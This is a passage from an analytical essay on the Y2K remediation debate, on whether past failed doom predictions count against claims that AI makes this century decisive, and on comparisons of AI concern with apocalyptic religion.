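American businesses and governments spent the $100 billion mostly on engineers' work. Officials mainly coordinated that work and tried to keep the public calm. Some households stored food, and a few writers and preachers predicted that society would collapse. These groups had different beliefs and took different risks, so the value of the repairs does not show whether storing food was sensible.

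In February 1998 President Clinton set up a council under John Koskinen to coordinate preparations. In November 1999 Koskinen correctly told Congress that electricity, telephones, finance and transport would cope with the date change, although "not every system will be fixed" (International Information Programs' *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations* (1999)). He flew to New York on New Year's Eve to show that he meant it (Uenuma 2019). But Umpleby points out that officials had also said they wanted to prevent panic, so people had reason to wonder whether cheerful reports were accurate or only meant to calm them.

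Survivalists expected power, banks and food supplies to fail together. In the Los Angeles Times article *Y2K or Not Y2K*, a computer consultant described people who planned to hide in the hills with six months' supplies and bullets. Some hoped that a simpler and better society would follow the collapse. Gary North, a fundamentalist Christian writer, combined these fears with religious expectations of the end. Quiggin (2005) argues in *The Y2K scare* that such people unintentionally helped officials, who could present full remediation as the sensible middle position between panic and doing nothing.

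Most American households did little to prepare. After January 1, 2000, 61% of Americans said they had done nothing and about a quarter said they had stocked up, according to CBS News' *Poll*. Before then, the share who told Gallup they would stockpile food and water had risen from 26% in December 1998 to 42% a year later. But people agreed more readily when interviewers suggested a precaution. According to Gallup, 40% in an earlier survey said yes when asked directly about stockpiling, while 55% of those asked an open question named no precaution.

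### What went wrong in January 2000

The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem published the fullest official account of the results, *Y2K Aftermath*, on 29 February 2000. The report put American spending at about $100 billion, of which the federal government spent $8.5 billion. The total was a Commerce Department estimate, and two research firms estimated $134 billion and $150–225 billion.

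The committee listed faults from news reports and other sources, though it could not verify each one or prove that the date had caused it. Among them were:

- A ground station for a military intelligence satellite failed shortly after midnight Greenwich time.
- A bank's computer problem delayed $50 million in Medicare payments by a day.
- Merchants who had not installed a free software upgrade charged some credit cards twice.
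- In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down.

Some repairs also caused problems. One Florida county sent 20,000 customers their utility bills a month late after changes meant to prevent Y2K faults, and new software filled the government pages of the Milwaukee telephone directory with errors.

The Senate committee concluded that the effort was justified because testimony in 1998 and early 1999 had convinced it that the risks of inaction were too serious for a smaller effort. This is the right kind of reason, since it depends on what people knew when they had to decide. But the committee was judging a campaign it had helped to lead, having held 35 hearings and written hundreds of letters urging organisations to act.

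Its own figures also undermine part of the case for the work. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 20,000 to 30,000 of every million embedded chips to fail. After further testing in the last quarter of 1999, the estimate fell to 10 in every million. If the later figure was right, the earlier one was at least 2,000 times too high. The most frightening forecasts, such as those of long power cuts, had depended heavily on these chips failing. The correction did not weaken the case for repairing the software of banks and government agencies, where engineers could see the faulty code.

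### Why did Italy, Russia and small firms fare so well?

In *Separating Hype from Reality*, David Eddy, a programmer often credited with coining the term "Y2K", complains that people call the bug a hoax because the repairs succeeded, an example of the preparedness paradox. At the time, however, most Americans credited the repairs. 63% told CBS News that the repairs explained the lack of problems, while only 32% thought the problems had never been serious. But the paradox cannot by itself explain why people who made few repairs also had few problems.

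John Quiggin, an Australian economist who had called the danger exaggerated before 2000, bases his main argument on those who prepared late or not at all. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Many small businesses and schools in other countries did nothing. Quiggin concludes that most organisations should have chosen "fix on failure", repairing a fault only if it caused trouble. He would have kept thorough repairs for the few systems that had to run without interruption.

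He also thinks people could have known this in advance. Gartner, a consultancy, had estimated that 35% of failures would come during 1999, as firms began to process dates in the following year. Quiggin saw no reports of critical systems failing that year, so he expected none in 2000. This goes too far, because the quiet year was good evidence against many critical failures but not against a few. If three had been due, each with a 35% chance of arriving in 1999, the chance of seeing none that year would have been 0.65³, or about 27%. With ten due, it would have been about 1%.

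Defenders of the repairs have offered several explanations for the lucky countries, and some are better than others.

Late starters could use patches that software companies had written and lists of equipment that others had tested. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), set up under the United Nations to help governments exchange information, reported that repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996 but eventually only a few cents. At three cents a line, a 500,000-line program would cost $15,000 to repair instead of at least $500,000. Quiggin asks why Australia should not have waited and copied others too. It probably should have for ordinary office systems, but if every bank had waited, nobody would have developed the cheap tools.

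Italy's government started its Y2K work late, but companies operating there started earlier. When the Italian coordinator contacted important utilities, they told him that the problem had been fixed. Umpleby, who heard this at a conference of Y2K managers in January 2000, thinks multinational companies had been working with the utilities without telling the government. *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*, a newspaper report from the same month, describes Motorola paying for extra staff to support Italian paging and radio networks. Such work explains why the power stayed on, but not why Italian schools and shops had so little trouble.

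**Late repairs and clock rollbacks.** The Senate committee thought forecasters had underestimated how much work countries did in the last two months of 1999. Many organisations also set their clocks back, perhaps to 1972, when the days of the week fell on the same dates as in 2000. A rollback leaves the fault in place, but it costs almost nothing and gives engineers time. The use of rollbacks is therefore also evidence that a complete repair by January was often unnecessary.

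**Lower dependence on computers.** In *A Y2K Point of View on Economic and Cultural Developments*, Pozdniakov and Umpleby (2000) found that new businesses in Russia could grow without using information technology systematically. Russian engineers could also run power stations by hand. Quiggin observes that this explanation is much weaker for Italy. The International Y2K Cooperation Center's index of countries' spending, which adjusts for the number of automated systems, still ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, so having fewer computers cannot explain most of that gap.

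Organisations had little reason to publicise their mistakes. The Senate committee found that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents to the international centre, although reliable news services had reported many. The President's Council, in a passage quoted by Quiggin, noted that more than 70% of companies had already had Y2K faults before 1 January 2000, nearly all of them unknown to the public. The bug was therefore widespread, but this also supports Quiggin, because a fault that staff can repair before customers notice is a good candidate for fix on failure.

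Russia is a poor example of a country that did nothing about the bug and escaped harm. In spring 1999, the systems that monitored nuclear reactors in Russia and Ukraine could not handle the year 2000. Without them, operators would have had to shut down the reactors in winter while still finding electricity to cool them. American and European organisations helped local engineers repair the essential equipment. The comparison between countries therefore gives fairly good reason to think most offices could have waited, but little reason to think the same of power stations and banks.

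### Anderson's survey

The best evidence about small organisations comes from Anderson, who published his conclusion three weeks before 1 January 2000. In July 1998 he had told colleagues that Britain had roughly a 5% chance of serious national disruption, such as a power cut of more than two days, and a 20% chance of no measurable economic damage. The possibility of chaos was one of his reasons for buying a secluded country house with a wood stove and a well.

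Anderson then helped survey the University of Cambridge, whose hundred or more departments and about thirty colleges resemble small and medium-sized businesses. Most systems had no fault. Staff could fix many of the others by resetting the date in January, or could ignore a wrong date on a printout. A few machines needed replacing, but even then people had alternatives, such as having a locksmith replace a failed electronic door lock with an ordinary one in half an hour. None of the faults would have seriously disrupted the university if staff had ignored them until January 2000. Anderson concluded that the average small business owner who was doing nothing was acting rationally.

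Manufacturers had already supplied patches for the university's most expensive affected equipment, including scanners, so his survey does not show that the repair work was unnecessary. He still worried that a large bank might not finish in time, but he had changed his mind about the country as a whole after looking at actual systems, which few forecasters had done. He spent New Year at the country house without repairing its broken well.

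### How likely did a disaster have to be?

Under the formula, the whole American effort was worth its cost if the expected loss it prevented, plus its retained value *V*, exceeded $100 billion. The table shows how high the chance of averting a loss (*p* × *r*) had to be to meet that condition, first if the work left no lasting benefits, then if it left benefits worth $30 billion.

| Size of the loss | Chance needed, *V* = 0 | Chance needed, *V* = $30 billion |
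|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 50% | 35% |
| $500 billion | 20% | 14% |
| $1 trillion | 10% | 7% |

The American economy produced about $9.6 trillion in 1999, so $200 billion was roughly one week's output and $1 trillion was more than five weeks'. A 10% chance of averting the larger loss is believable if the alternative was to repair nothing, not even the programs that ran payments and payrolls. Anderson's 5% does not contradict this, because he was estimating the risk that remained in Britain while engineers were making repairs.

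The real choice was between repairing everything and repairing what mattered most, since nobody seriously proposed repairing nothing. Suppose that without any repairs there was a 20% chance of losing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $200 billion. Repairing the critical systems costs $40 billion and removes 90% of that loss, saving $180 billion. Checking everything else costs $60 billion and removes another 5%, saving $10 billion. The whole programme looks like a success because it saves $190 billion for $100 billion, but the second part costs $50 billion more than it saves. The split is invented, but it shows how the Senate committee could be right about the total while Quiggin is right that people wasted a great deal of money.

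Managers had little reason to look for that waste. A manager who waited could expect to be blamed, and perhaps sued, if anything failed, while one who checked every fax machine could later say the checks had worked. Quiggin suggests officially assigning someone to argue against a consensus. He also complains that Australia spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars but afterwards produced only a 17-page report, which did not try to compare costs and benefits.

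The lasting value of the work is hard to estimate but was certainly above zero. Organisations retired old systems and learned which ones they had. The Defense Department, for example, had not previously known how many critical systems it had. For the first time, emergency managers in all 50 states worked with FEMA ahead of a single hazard. Some "Y2K spending" was also ordinary investment. Yuba City in California began planning in 1996 to replace an ageing computer for about $690,000, and the new system was largely ready for 2000, according to the Los Angeles Times (2000). If the city would have bought the system anyway, the purchase hardly counts as a cost of the bug.

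### Which precautions made sense?

Repairing critical systems was worth the cost. Engineers could demonstrate the fault, a failure could spread through payments or power supplies, and large programs took years to repair, so waiting for them to break would have been reckless. In *Y2K*, a blog post written 25 years later, Quiggin accepts that such repairs were necessary. An engineer who had worked on medical laboratory software replied to the post that he had found date faults that could have affected tests for millions of patients in Queensland, and that blood samples would spoil while the software was being fixed. One anonymous recollection is weak evidence, but it shows why a short failure can sometimes do lasting harm.

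For most small firms, fix on failure, or waiting to repair faults until they appeared, was the better policy. They could write invoices by hand for a few days, and an expert's visit might cost more than the fault. Officials advised against waiting, and Koskinen was still worried in late 1999 about organisations that planned to do so. Quiggin now writes that the official American report endorsed fix on failure for small businesses, but the passage he quoted in 2005 says only that companies could fix most faults without anyone noticing. Cheap precautions were still worth taking. The merchants who charged customers twice could have avoided it with a free upgrade.

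Households had good reason to keep a few days of food and water, which they could eat later or use after a storm. Larger stockpiles could cause the shortage people feared. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Poll Finds Chicago Residents Anxious About Y2K Woes* (1999), some Chicago residents expected no computer problems but planned to stock up in case their neighbours emptied the shops. Stockpiling medicines was more dangerous. Anderson describes a British medical practice that began giving vulnerable patients 90 days' supply instead of 30. If every practice had done this in the same month, demand for those drugs would have tripled, and some patients might have gone without insulin. In the formula, *r* would then be negative for the country, even though each patient with the extra supply was safer. Withdrawing all one's savings carried the same danger for banks, and giving up a job to move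 to the hills cost a lot and retained little value.

### Loeb's comparison with AI

Loeb concedes that Y2K cannot show whether AI will end the world. He thinks people who worry about AI should pay more attention to less dramatic dangers. Storing years as two digits was a dull technical choice that saved money, and thirty years later even people who never touched a computer depended on systems that did this. He asks which choices about AI might cause similar trouble, now that banks, telephone networks and energy companies are building AI into their work.

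This question is useful whether or not Y2K was ever likely to cause a catastrophe. But the Y2K remedy will be harder to apply to AI. Y2K engineers knew what the fault was and when it would matter, and they could test a repair by moving a clock forward. Nobody can do that for an AI system whose faults are still unknown. Even finding a fault early may not be enough, since Anderson's bank knew in 1986 roughly when its new software would fail and installed it anyway.

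## Do past failed predictions count against the claim that AI makes this century decisive?

Miller's followers expected the world to end in 1844, and Camping's expected it to end in 2011. Harold Urey thought nuclear war was inevitable, and survivalists expected society to collapse when the year 2000 began. All of them were wrong. A sceptic can argue that many groups have thought their own time decisive and nearly all were mistaken, so people who now believe this because of AI are probably mistaken too. Their record is a good reason not to trust alarm by itself, but it is much weaker evidence that any particular alarm is false.

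### A century of technological doom

The argument from failed predictions is strongest when it uses predictions about technology, because AI forecasts aren't based on scripture. In April 2026 Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about industry and society, collected such predictions in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in *Palladium*. He begins after the First World War, when many people concluded that ever more powerful weapons would destroy civilisation. In 1932 the former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin spoke of the next war, when "European civilisation is wiped out, as it will be". Later generations feared nuclear explosions, radiation, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted mines, pollution, global warming and, most recently, AI.

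Landau-Taylor thinks these fears spread in a similar way. Experts describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Some of them then argue, on less well-supported assumptions, that it could happen within a decade or two, and activists and journalists drop the experts' caveats. After twenty or thirty years without a disaster, people lose interest, although nobody has refuted the original idea. He believes people who fear AI have made the same unjustified leap from "possible" to "soon".

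He also concedes that people should judge each prediction on its technical merits, so his list cannot settle whether AI is dangerous. It can only affect how suspicious a reader should be before looking at the evidence, and some of his examples are doubtful even for that purpose.

| Prediction | Did the event it depended on happen? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The next great war will wipe out European civilisation | Yes | Wrong, though the war killed about 7% of Europeans by Landau-Taylor's estimate |
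| Cobalt bombs will make the whole earth radioactive | No, nobody built one | Untested, and physically doubtful |
| Nuclear war will bring a nuclear winter | No | Untested and disputed |
| Overpopulation will cause mass starvation in the 1970s | Yes, the population kept growing | Wrong |
| Global warming will bring catastrophe by a stated date | Yes, the earth has warmed | Wrong wherever the date has passed |

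Landau-Taylor argues that the models behind nuclear winter have failed when compared with real fires. Smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells in 1991 did not rise as predicted, and Canadian wildfire smoke cleared from the stratosphere in 2017 faster than the models implied. But the Canadian smoke did reach the stratosphere, as the theory requires, and neither fire was much like a burning city. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) identifies major uncertainties and gaps in the data at every stage between the explosions and their effects. It also calls for researchers to concentrate less on extreme cases, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. That partly supports the sceptics. Scientists have neither confirmed nor refuted nuclear winter. The prediction was about what would follow a large nuclear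 war, and there hasn't been one, so it cannot have failed yet.

Landau-Taylor's case is stronger for dated predictions about the climate. Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, reviewed forecasts of climate catastrophe. They found 79 made since 1970, according to *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a summary from their university. By the end of 2020, the dates for 48 of them had passed, and all 48 were wrong. Forecasters typically put the catastrophe about twenty years away, both before and after 2000.

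However, the 48 failed forecasts are not a fair sample of the 79. Only 11 of the 79 were made before 2000, so at least 37 of the failed ones were made later and set dates about twenty years ahead or less. Forecasts with more distant dates could not have failed yet.

Fischbeck also points out that much of climate science is solid, and that the usual mistake is to leap from a physical change to its human consequences without allowing for people's ability to adapt. Temperatures have risen roughly as climate models projected. Landau-Taylor is right that warming has not made the earth uninhabitable, but he is far more optimistic than most climate scientists in expecting only "moderate problems" from several degrees of warming.

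### The population scare

The population scare is a clear case of a failed prediction, and it also did great harm. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the American biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed many people in that decade, notably in Bangladesh and Ethiopia, but far fewer than Ehrlich predicted. The world's population has grown from about 3.5 billion when the book appeared to more than eight billion now, and there is more food per person.

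Ehrlich's defenders cannot plausibly say that his warning prevented the famine. Plant breeders had been developing high-yielding wheat since the 1940s, and Indian farmers were sowing it before he published. Birth rates fell in most countries, but too late to explain why the 1970s passed without mass starvation.

Indian officials and foreign donors had worried about population growth since the 1950s. In 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties, and her government began a coercive sterilisation campaign. Local officials had quotas, and some withheld salaries or ration cards from people who refused. In some places police rounded men up. Doctors sterilised about eight million people in a year, and an official inquiry later recorded more than 1,700 deaths after the operations.

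This campaign had its own roots in Indian politics, and Ehrlich's book did not cause it. But he had supported an earlier proposal to sterilise Indian fathers of three or more children, calling it "coercion in a good cause". Robert McNamara, then president of the World Bank, visited India during the campaign and praised the government's resolve. People who expected mass starvation found it easier to excuse force. Poor villagers suffered most from that force, though they had no say in the forecast.

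### Which past cases should count?

A base rate is the share of past claims that proved true, so it depends on which claims a person counts. In *the doomers were right*, algon33 recalls that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, has compared fears about AI with old fears about coffee. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes about AI risk, attacked this kind of argument in 2024. A single false alarm shows only that false alarms happen, and anyone can reply with a danger that people neglected, such as tobacco or leaded petrol. False alarms are a useful guide only if they outnumber the neglected dangers, and Alexander doubts that anyone has shown this.

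No dated religious prophecy of the end of the world has come true. Warnings based on scientific evidence have done better. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 cases in which critics claimed that governments had regulated a harmless product or activity. They confirmed only four as false alarms. In about a third of the cases the risk was real, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. One of the supposed false alarms was acid rain, which had damaged mountain forests in the eastern United States.

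Hansen and Tickner's work is good evidence that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable, but its one-in-22 figure is not a base rate for warnings in general. They favour precaution, and they counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on it and later research gave high confidence that there was no danger. That rule excluded the claim that the measles vaccine causes autism, because no government restricted the vaccine.

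Some warnings were sound, and governments acted on them in time. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first clear signal about CFCs to 1974, when chemists warned that these gases, used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 researchers reported a large hole over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to cut production of CFCs. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering. The hole is independent evidence that the danger was real, though someone who counted only disasters would record the warning as a false alarm.

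Earlier predictions about AI itself are perhaps the closest comparison. Landau-Taylor notes that specialists have previously believed they were close to building a general intelligence, and that disappointment and cuts followed. These failures count for more than Miller's because they concern the same technology. But the specialists were judging much weaker machines, so their errors are better evidence against predicting dates confidently than against the possibility of building a general intelligence.

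The base rate is harder to state if the class includes every claim that the present is important. The Qin adviser Li Si was right that his ruler's moment was important, since Qin had conquered all its rivals by 221 BCE, but he was probably wrong that such a moment came only once in 10,000 ages. Only one period can be the most important in history, so nearly everyone who claims to live in it must be wrong, however well they reason. Claims to live in one of the important periods have a much better record.

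A reference class can also be too small. In January 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one of them died. As far as officials knew, every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the entire population. About 40 million Americans received the vaccine and some died as a result, but the epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of danger. His colleagues reasonably feared that distribution would then take too long, but they never properly discussed the idea at their meeting.

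### The disasters nobody could record

All past predictions of human extinction have been wrong, but anyone alive to check them would find this however great the danger had been. If 1,000 civilisations each had a 10% chance of destroying themselves within a century, and another 1,000 each had a 0.1% chance, about 900 of the first group and about 999 of the second would survive. Historians in every surviving civilisation would find that all past predictions of extinction were wrong, so they could not use that fact to work out which group they belonged to.

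This argument protects only predictions that everyone will die. Survivors would have recorded the famine that Ehrlich expected, or a nuclear war that killed two-thirds of humanity, so the fact that neither happened counts against those predictions. People can also record near misses, and historians on the more dangerous planets should find more of them. Alexander (2024), *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, suggests that humanity probably came closest to destroying itself in 1983, when a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a computer warning of American missiles was false. Alexander grants that the Cuban Missile Crisis may have been worse.

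### What a movement's existence adds

Past failures matter mainly because they show how easily people come to believe that their time is decisive. Suppose someone who has not yet heard from anyone worried about AI thinks there is a 2% chance that AI makes this century decisive. Suppose also that a movement of believers would have a 90% chance of arising if the claim were true, and a 60% chance if it were false.

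Out of 10,000 such cases, the claim would be true in 200, and a movement would arise in 180 of those. It would be false in the other 9,800, and a movement would arise in 5,880 of those. A movement would therefore exist in 6,060 cases, and its members would be right in 180 of them, or about 3%. Learning that a movement exists raises the chance that its claim is true from 2% to about 3%.

Suppose the person then finds separate evidence that is ten times more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. For example, it might appear in half the true cases and a twentieth of the false ones. That leaves 90 true cases and 294 false ones, so the chance that the claim is true rises to about 23%.

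| Starting chance | After learning that a movement exists | After the separate evidence as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 3% | 23% |
| 10% | 14% | 63% |

The numbers are invented, but they show how the historical record affects the estimate. Each movement that formed around a false belief is a reason to raise the 60%. If it rose to 90%, the existence of believers would not be evidence, so the chance would stay at 2%. The chance would fall below 2% only if movements were more likely to form around false claims than around true ones. Past failures can therefore cancel the weight of other people's belief, but not the separate evidence.

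That evidence has to be independent of the belief it supports. A survey of people who joined the movement because they expected powerful AI soon would mostly count their belief twice. MacAskill and Moorhouse used the growth of AI research effort in 2025 to argue that progress would speed up. That growth is better evidence because sceptics can measure it too, though they can still dispute how much it implies about the future.

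### How special is one lifetime?

The results in the table depend heavily on the starting chance, and writers disagree widely about how to choose it. The American essayist Freddie deBoer, in *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, treats all periods of time as equally likely to be special. If the human species lasts 300,000 years, he argues, a 100-year lifetime is very unlikely to include its most important period. Such a lifetime covers 0.033% of that span, though he gives the figure as 0.33%. He concludes that people should assume their own time is ordinary unless they have extraordinary evidence otherwise.

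Alexander replies that this method works for asteroid strikes, which are as likely in one century as another, but not for events that depend on people or technology. About 7% of all the people who have ever lived are alive today. He estimates that about 15% of technical and economic progress, measured proportionally, has happened within deBoer's lifetime. Changes as large as the agricultural and industrial revolutions have happened twice, so he doubles the 15% to get a 30% chance of another in a lifetime.

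Alexander is right that nobody would expect nuclear weapons to be as likely in the Stone Age as in the twentieth century. But his 30% estimate assumes that further progress will produce such revolutions as often as past progress did, and two cases are very little evidence for that. A technological revolution also might not be decisive for the long-run future. More importantly, he points out that observation can quickly overcome a low initial probability. Few babies are born in Los Angeles, but a baby who could see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward would have good reason to think she was born there.

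### MacAskill's base-rate argument

MacAskill's case against the hinge of history depends much less on failed predictions than the sceptic's argument does. He starts from the number of people who may ever live, and argues that before looking at any evidence, a person should put their chance of being among the *m* most influential people in a population of *n* at *m/n*. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in 100 million. The chance is far lower if humanity settles even a small part of the galaxy.

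MacAskill adds that the hinge claim is "fishy" as well as unlikely. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely improbable, and nobody doubts the order they see. But if the cards come out in perfect sequence, the obvious explanation is that nobody shuffled them. Similarly, when people conclude that they live at the most influential time ever, the likelier explanation is that they have reasoned badly. They notice present events more easily than past or future ones, and people who want more action to prevent extinction may be biased towards arguments that support it. Failed predictions are relevant because MacAskill cites humanity's poor record of judging which events matter as a reason to distrust such reasoning.

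To raise the probability of the claim from one in 100 million to one in ten, the evidence would have to be about ten million times more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. For a medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance, that factor is about three. In 2020 MacAskill fairly objected that the case for living at the hinge of history consisted of informal arguments, generally without data or trends. That objection is weaker now, partly because of his own later work, but trends alone could hardly provide a factor of ten million.

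MacAskill also accepts that the present is unusual. If the economy grew by only 2% a year for 10,000 years, there would be about 10^19 times today's entire economy for every atom in the galaxy. Growth must therefore slow, and a period of fast growth is more likely to include the invention of a critical technology. He calls this the strongest argument for the claim that we live at the hinge of history. But it would apply almost equally well to the next few centuries, so it doesn't show that people should spend their resources now.

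### Mogensen's reply

In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) objects that MacAskill has changed the claim. MacAskill's version assumes that an astronomical number of people will live in the future. But many people believe we live at the hinge of history because they fear that humanity will soon die out. If MacAskill's version were known to be true, nobody would need to worry about extinction this century.

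If humanity has *N* centuries left, the starting chance that this century is the most influential of them is 1/*N*. When *N* is uncertain, the starting chance is the average of 1/*N* over the possible futures, not 1 divided by the average *N*. Suppose humanity is equally likely to last 10 more centuries or 1,000. The average *N* is 505, and 1/505 is about 0.2%, but the starting chance is the average of 1/10 and 1/1,000, or about 5%. The possibility of a short future therefore raises the chance greatly, even if a long future is just as likely.

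Mogensen supposes a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. The chance of being among the million most influential people from now on is then at least one in 77,000. That is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure for a galactic future, but it is still small. Raising it to one in ten would take evidence about 8,600 times more likely if the claim were true than if it were false.

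Much depends on whether the claim is about a million people or a whole generation. If there is a 10% chance that this generation is the last, there is at least a 10% chance that it is the most influential one remaining, since no later generation would exist to be more influential. This helps an altruist only if the generation could do something to prevent its own extinction. Mogensen's correction is sound, but it does not settle the dispute, because a sceptic can reject the 10% estimate, and the chance of extinction is close to what the two sides were arguing about in the first place.

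### Why later people may have more influence

MacAskill's inductive argument is about influentialness, the good that resources can do if people spend them directly, and not about failed predictions. He argues that influentialness has risen as people have gained knowledge and opportunities. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could raise storms, accepted slavery, and had no idea how long humanity might last. Even in 1970 nobody had thought of nuclear winter. If knowledge keeps growing, people in later centuries should be able to do more good than people today, so altruists should save resources for them.

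The argument implies that the present is the most influential time so far, but that better times to act will follow. However, a rising trend can end suddenly. If people soon lock in their values or destroy themselves, wiser successors may never get the chance to act.

Mogensen also finds the distinction between spending and investing unclear. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting altruists as investment but seems to count changing a society's values as spending, although the two activities can be much the same. Even if direct spending has become more effective over time, as MacAskill's argument requires, this trend may not favour saving. Suppose a unit of resources spent directly did 1 unit of good in 1600 and does 100 today, and that investing it would have done exactly as much good as spending it in each period. An altruist today would have no reason to prefer saving, even though direct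 spending has become a hundred times more effective.

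## Where does the comparison of AI concern with apocalyptic religion hold, and where does it fail?

Other critics, rather than counting failed predictions, argue that beliefs about advanced AI retell an old religious story in which a corrupt world ends and a perfect one replaces it. Parts of this comparison are accurate. But some of these critics are describing people who hope that AI will make them immortal, and others are describing people who fear that it will kill everyone, so a point that is fair to one group is often wrong about the other.

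### Whom the critics have in mind

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, writes mainly about hopes for AI. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he found three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypses in popular books on robotics and AI. Both groups of writers felt alienated from the world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected to live there in purified bodies. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, imagined people escaping death by copying their minds into machines.

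Geraci uses "apocalyptic" strictly. In *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement*, an excerpt from a later book, he describes apocalyptic believers as "fundamentally optimistic" because they expect a better world to follow this one. He calls films that end with the destruction "eschatological" instead. By his definition, someone who thinks AI will kill everyone, with no better world to follow, is not an apocalyptic believer.

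The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres focus more on what drives the AI industry. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres considers transhumanism central to the group. Its followers want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body, mind and lifespan. Gebru and Torres trace the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which can have safety protocols, rather than a machine that is supposed to know everything.

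Torres argues in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that transhumanists lost the hope that religion gives and invented a replacement, with a heaven that people build and an AGI in the place of God. In this replacement religion, an AGI that turns on its makers is a demon. Torres therefore sees people who fear AI and people who want to speed it up as rival groups within the same movement. But Torres, the best-known advocate of the comparison, does not use it to argue that AI is safe. Torres told Religion News Service in *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) that even the best outcome of the race to AGI would eliminate the human species.

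In *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), Ruby Thelot divides millenarian stories into six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a utopia. Thelot then matches beliefs about AI to each stage and concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as a sign of ancient anxieties.

In *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the sociologist James Hughes warned people who think about catastrophes to watch for four habits: assuming that all will be well, assuming that all is lost, believing that nothing anyone does will matter, and believing that their own group has a unique part in saving the world. He wrote that he was not judging the evidence for any particular danger, and he called apocalyptic anxiety during the Cuban Missile Crisis "entirely warranted".

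### Ancestry, psychology and truth

Comparing AI concern with apocalyptic religion can support three claims: that beliefs about AI descend from religious beliefs, that people hold them for the same psychological reasons, or that they are just as false. Only the third is about whether AI is dangerous, and evidence for the first two does not establish it.

There is a fairly good case that AI concern and apocalyptic religion share intellectual roots. Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas, points out in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* that late medieval theologians worried about a God whose power had no moral limits. They distinguished the ways God had chosen to act from everything he was able to do, much as AI researchers now distinguish a system that shares human aims from one that may not. But Moynihan does not think such a history discredits an idea. He recalls a dispute between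 two German philosophers, Karl Löwith and Hans Blumenberg. Löwith argued in 1949 that the modern belief in progress was Christian hope in disguise, and therefore illegitimate. Blumenberg replied in 1964 that people began to believe in progress because the end of the world kept failing to arrive while their knowledge and inventions accumulated. In his view, they went wrong only when they expected progress to answer questions that religion had left behind, such as what history is for.

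An idea with religious connections can turn out to be right. Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed in 1931 that the universe had grown from a "primeval atom", and some physicists distrusted the theory partly because it reminded them of Genesis. Most of the doubters accepted it after 1965, when astronomers reported faint radiation left over from the early universe. Lemaître's vocation was a reason to examine his evidence carefully, and the evidence held up.

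Critics also dispute how much intellectual history the TESCREAL movements share. Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on AI, told Religion News Service that the framework ignores many strands in the history of AI. The rationalist writer Ozy Brennan objects to grouping people who expect AI to end or transform human life with the investor Marc Andreessen, who in Brennan's view expects it to matter about as much as the internet. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, Brennan adds that some of the repellent thought experiments Torres complains about are common throughout academic ethics.

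The psychological claim is plausible too. Torres left an evangelical church as a young adult and has said that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole". Kevin Kelly, a technology writer whom Hughes cites, noticed that people who predict an escape from death through technology usually date it within their own expected lifetimes. That is a good reason to distrust those dates, but people can have bad motives for believing something true. Some of the people who warned most loudly about the Y2K bug were hoping for the end of the world, but engineers could still find the two-digit years in the code.

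The science writer Adam Becker, quoted by Religion News Service, argues that people who predict destruction by superintelligence "serve the same interests" as those who promise it will solve everything, since both make the technology sound immensely powerful. This is a reason to check claims from AI companies, but it does not explain why people who want those companies to close give the same warnings.

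Thelot's argument fails because a warning can resemble apocalyptic religion and still be true. Thelot includes scientists who work out how to divert an asteroid among the possible rescues in the fifth stage. An astronomer who had found a real asteroid on course for the earth would also announce a coming disaster, describe the suffering it would cause, warn that humanity might not survive, and ask engineers to deflect it. The pattern fits true warnings as well as false ones, so it cannot help a government tell them apart.

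The six stages also combine the beliefs of different people. In Thelot's version, the prophecy is Kurzweil's promise that technology will free people from their bodies, while the threat to survival is the one Yudkowsky warns about. Thelot writes that the cataclysm in both religious and AI stories is "necessary for the arrival of paradise". That is true of the Book of Revelation, but Yudkowsky thinks the cataclysm would prevent any paradise.

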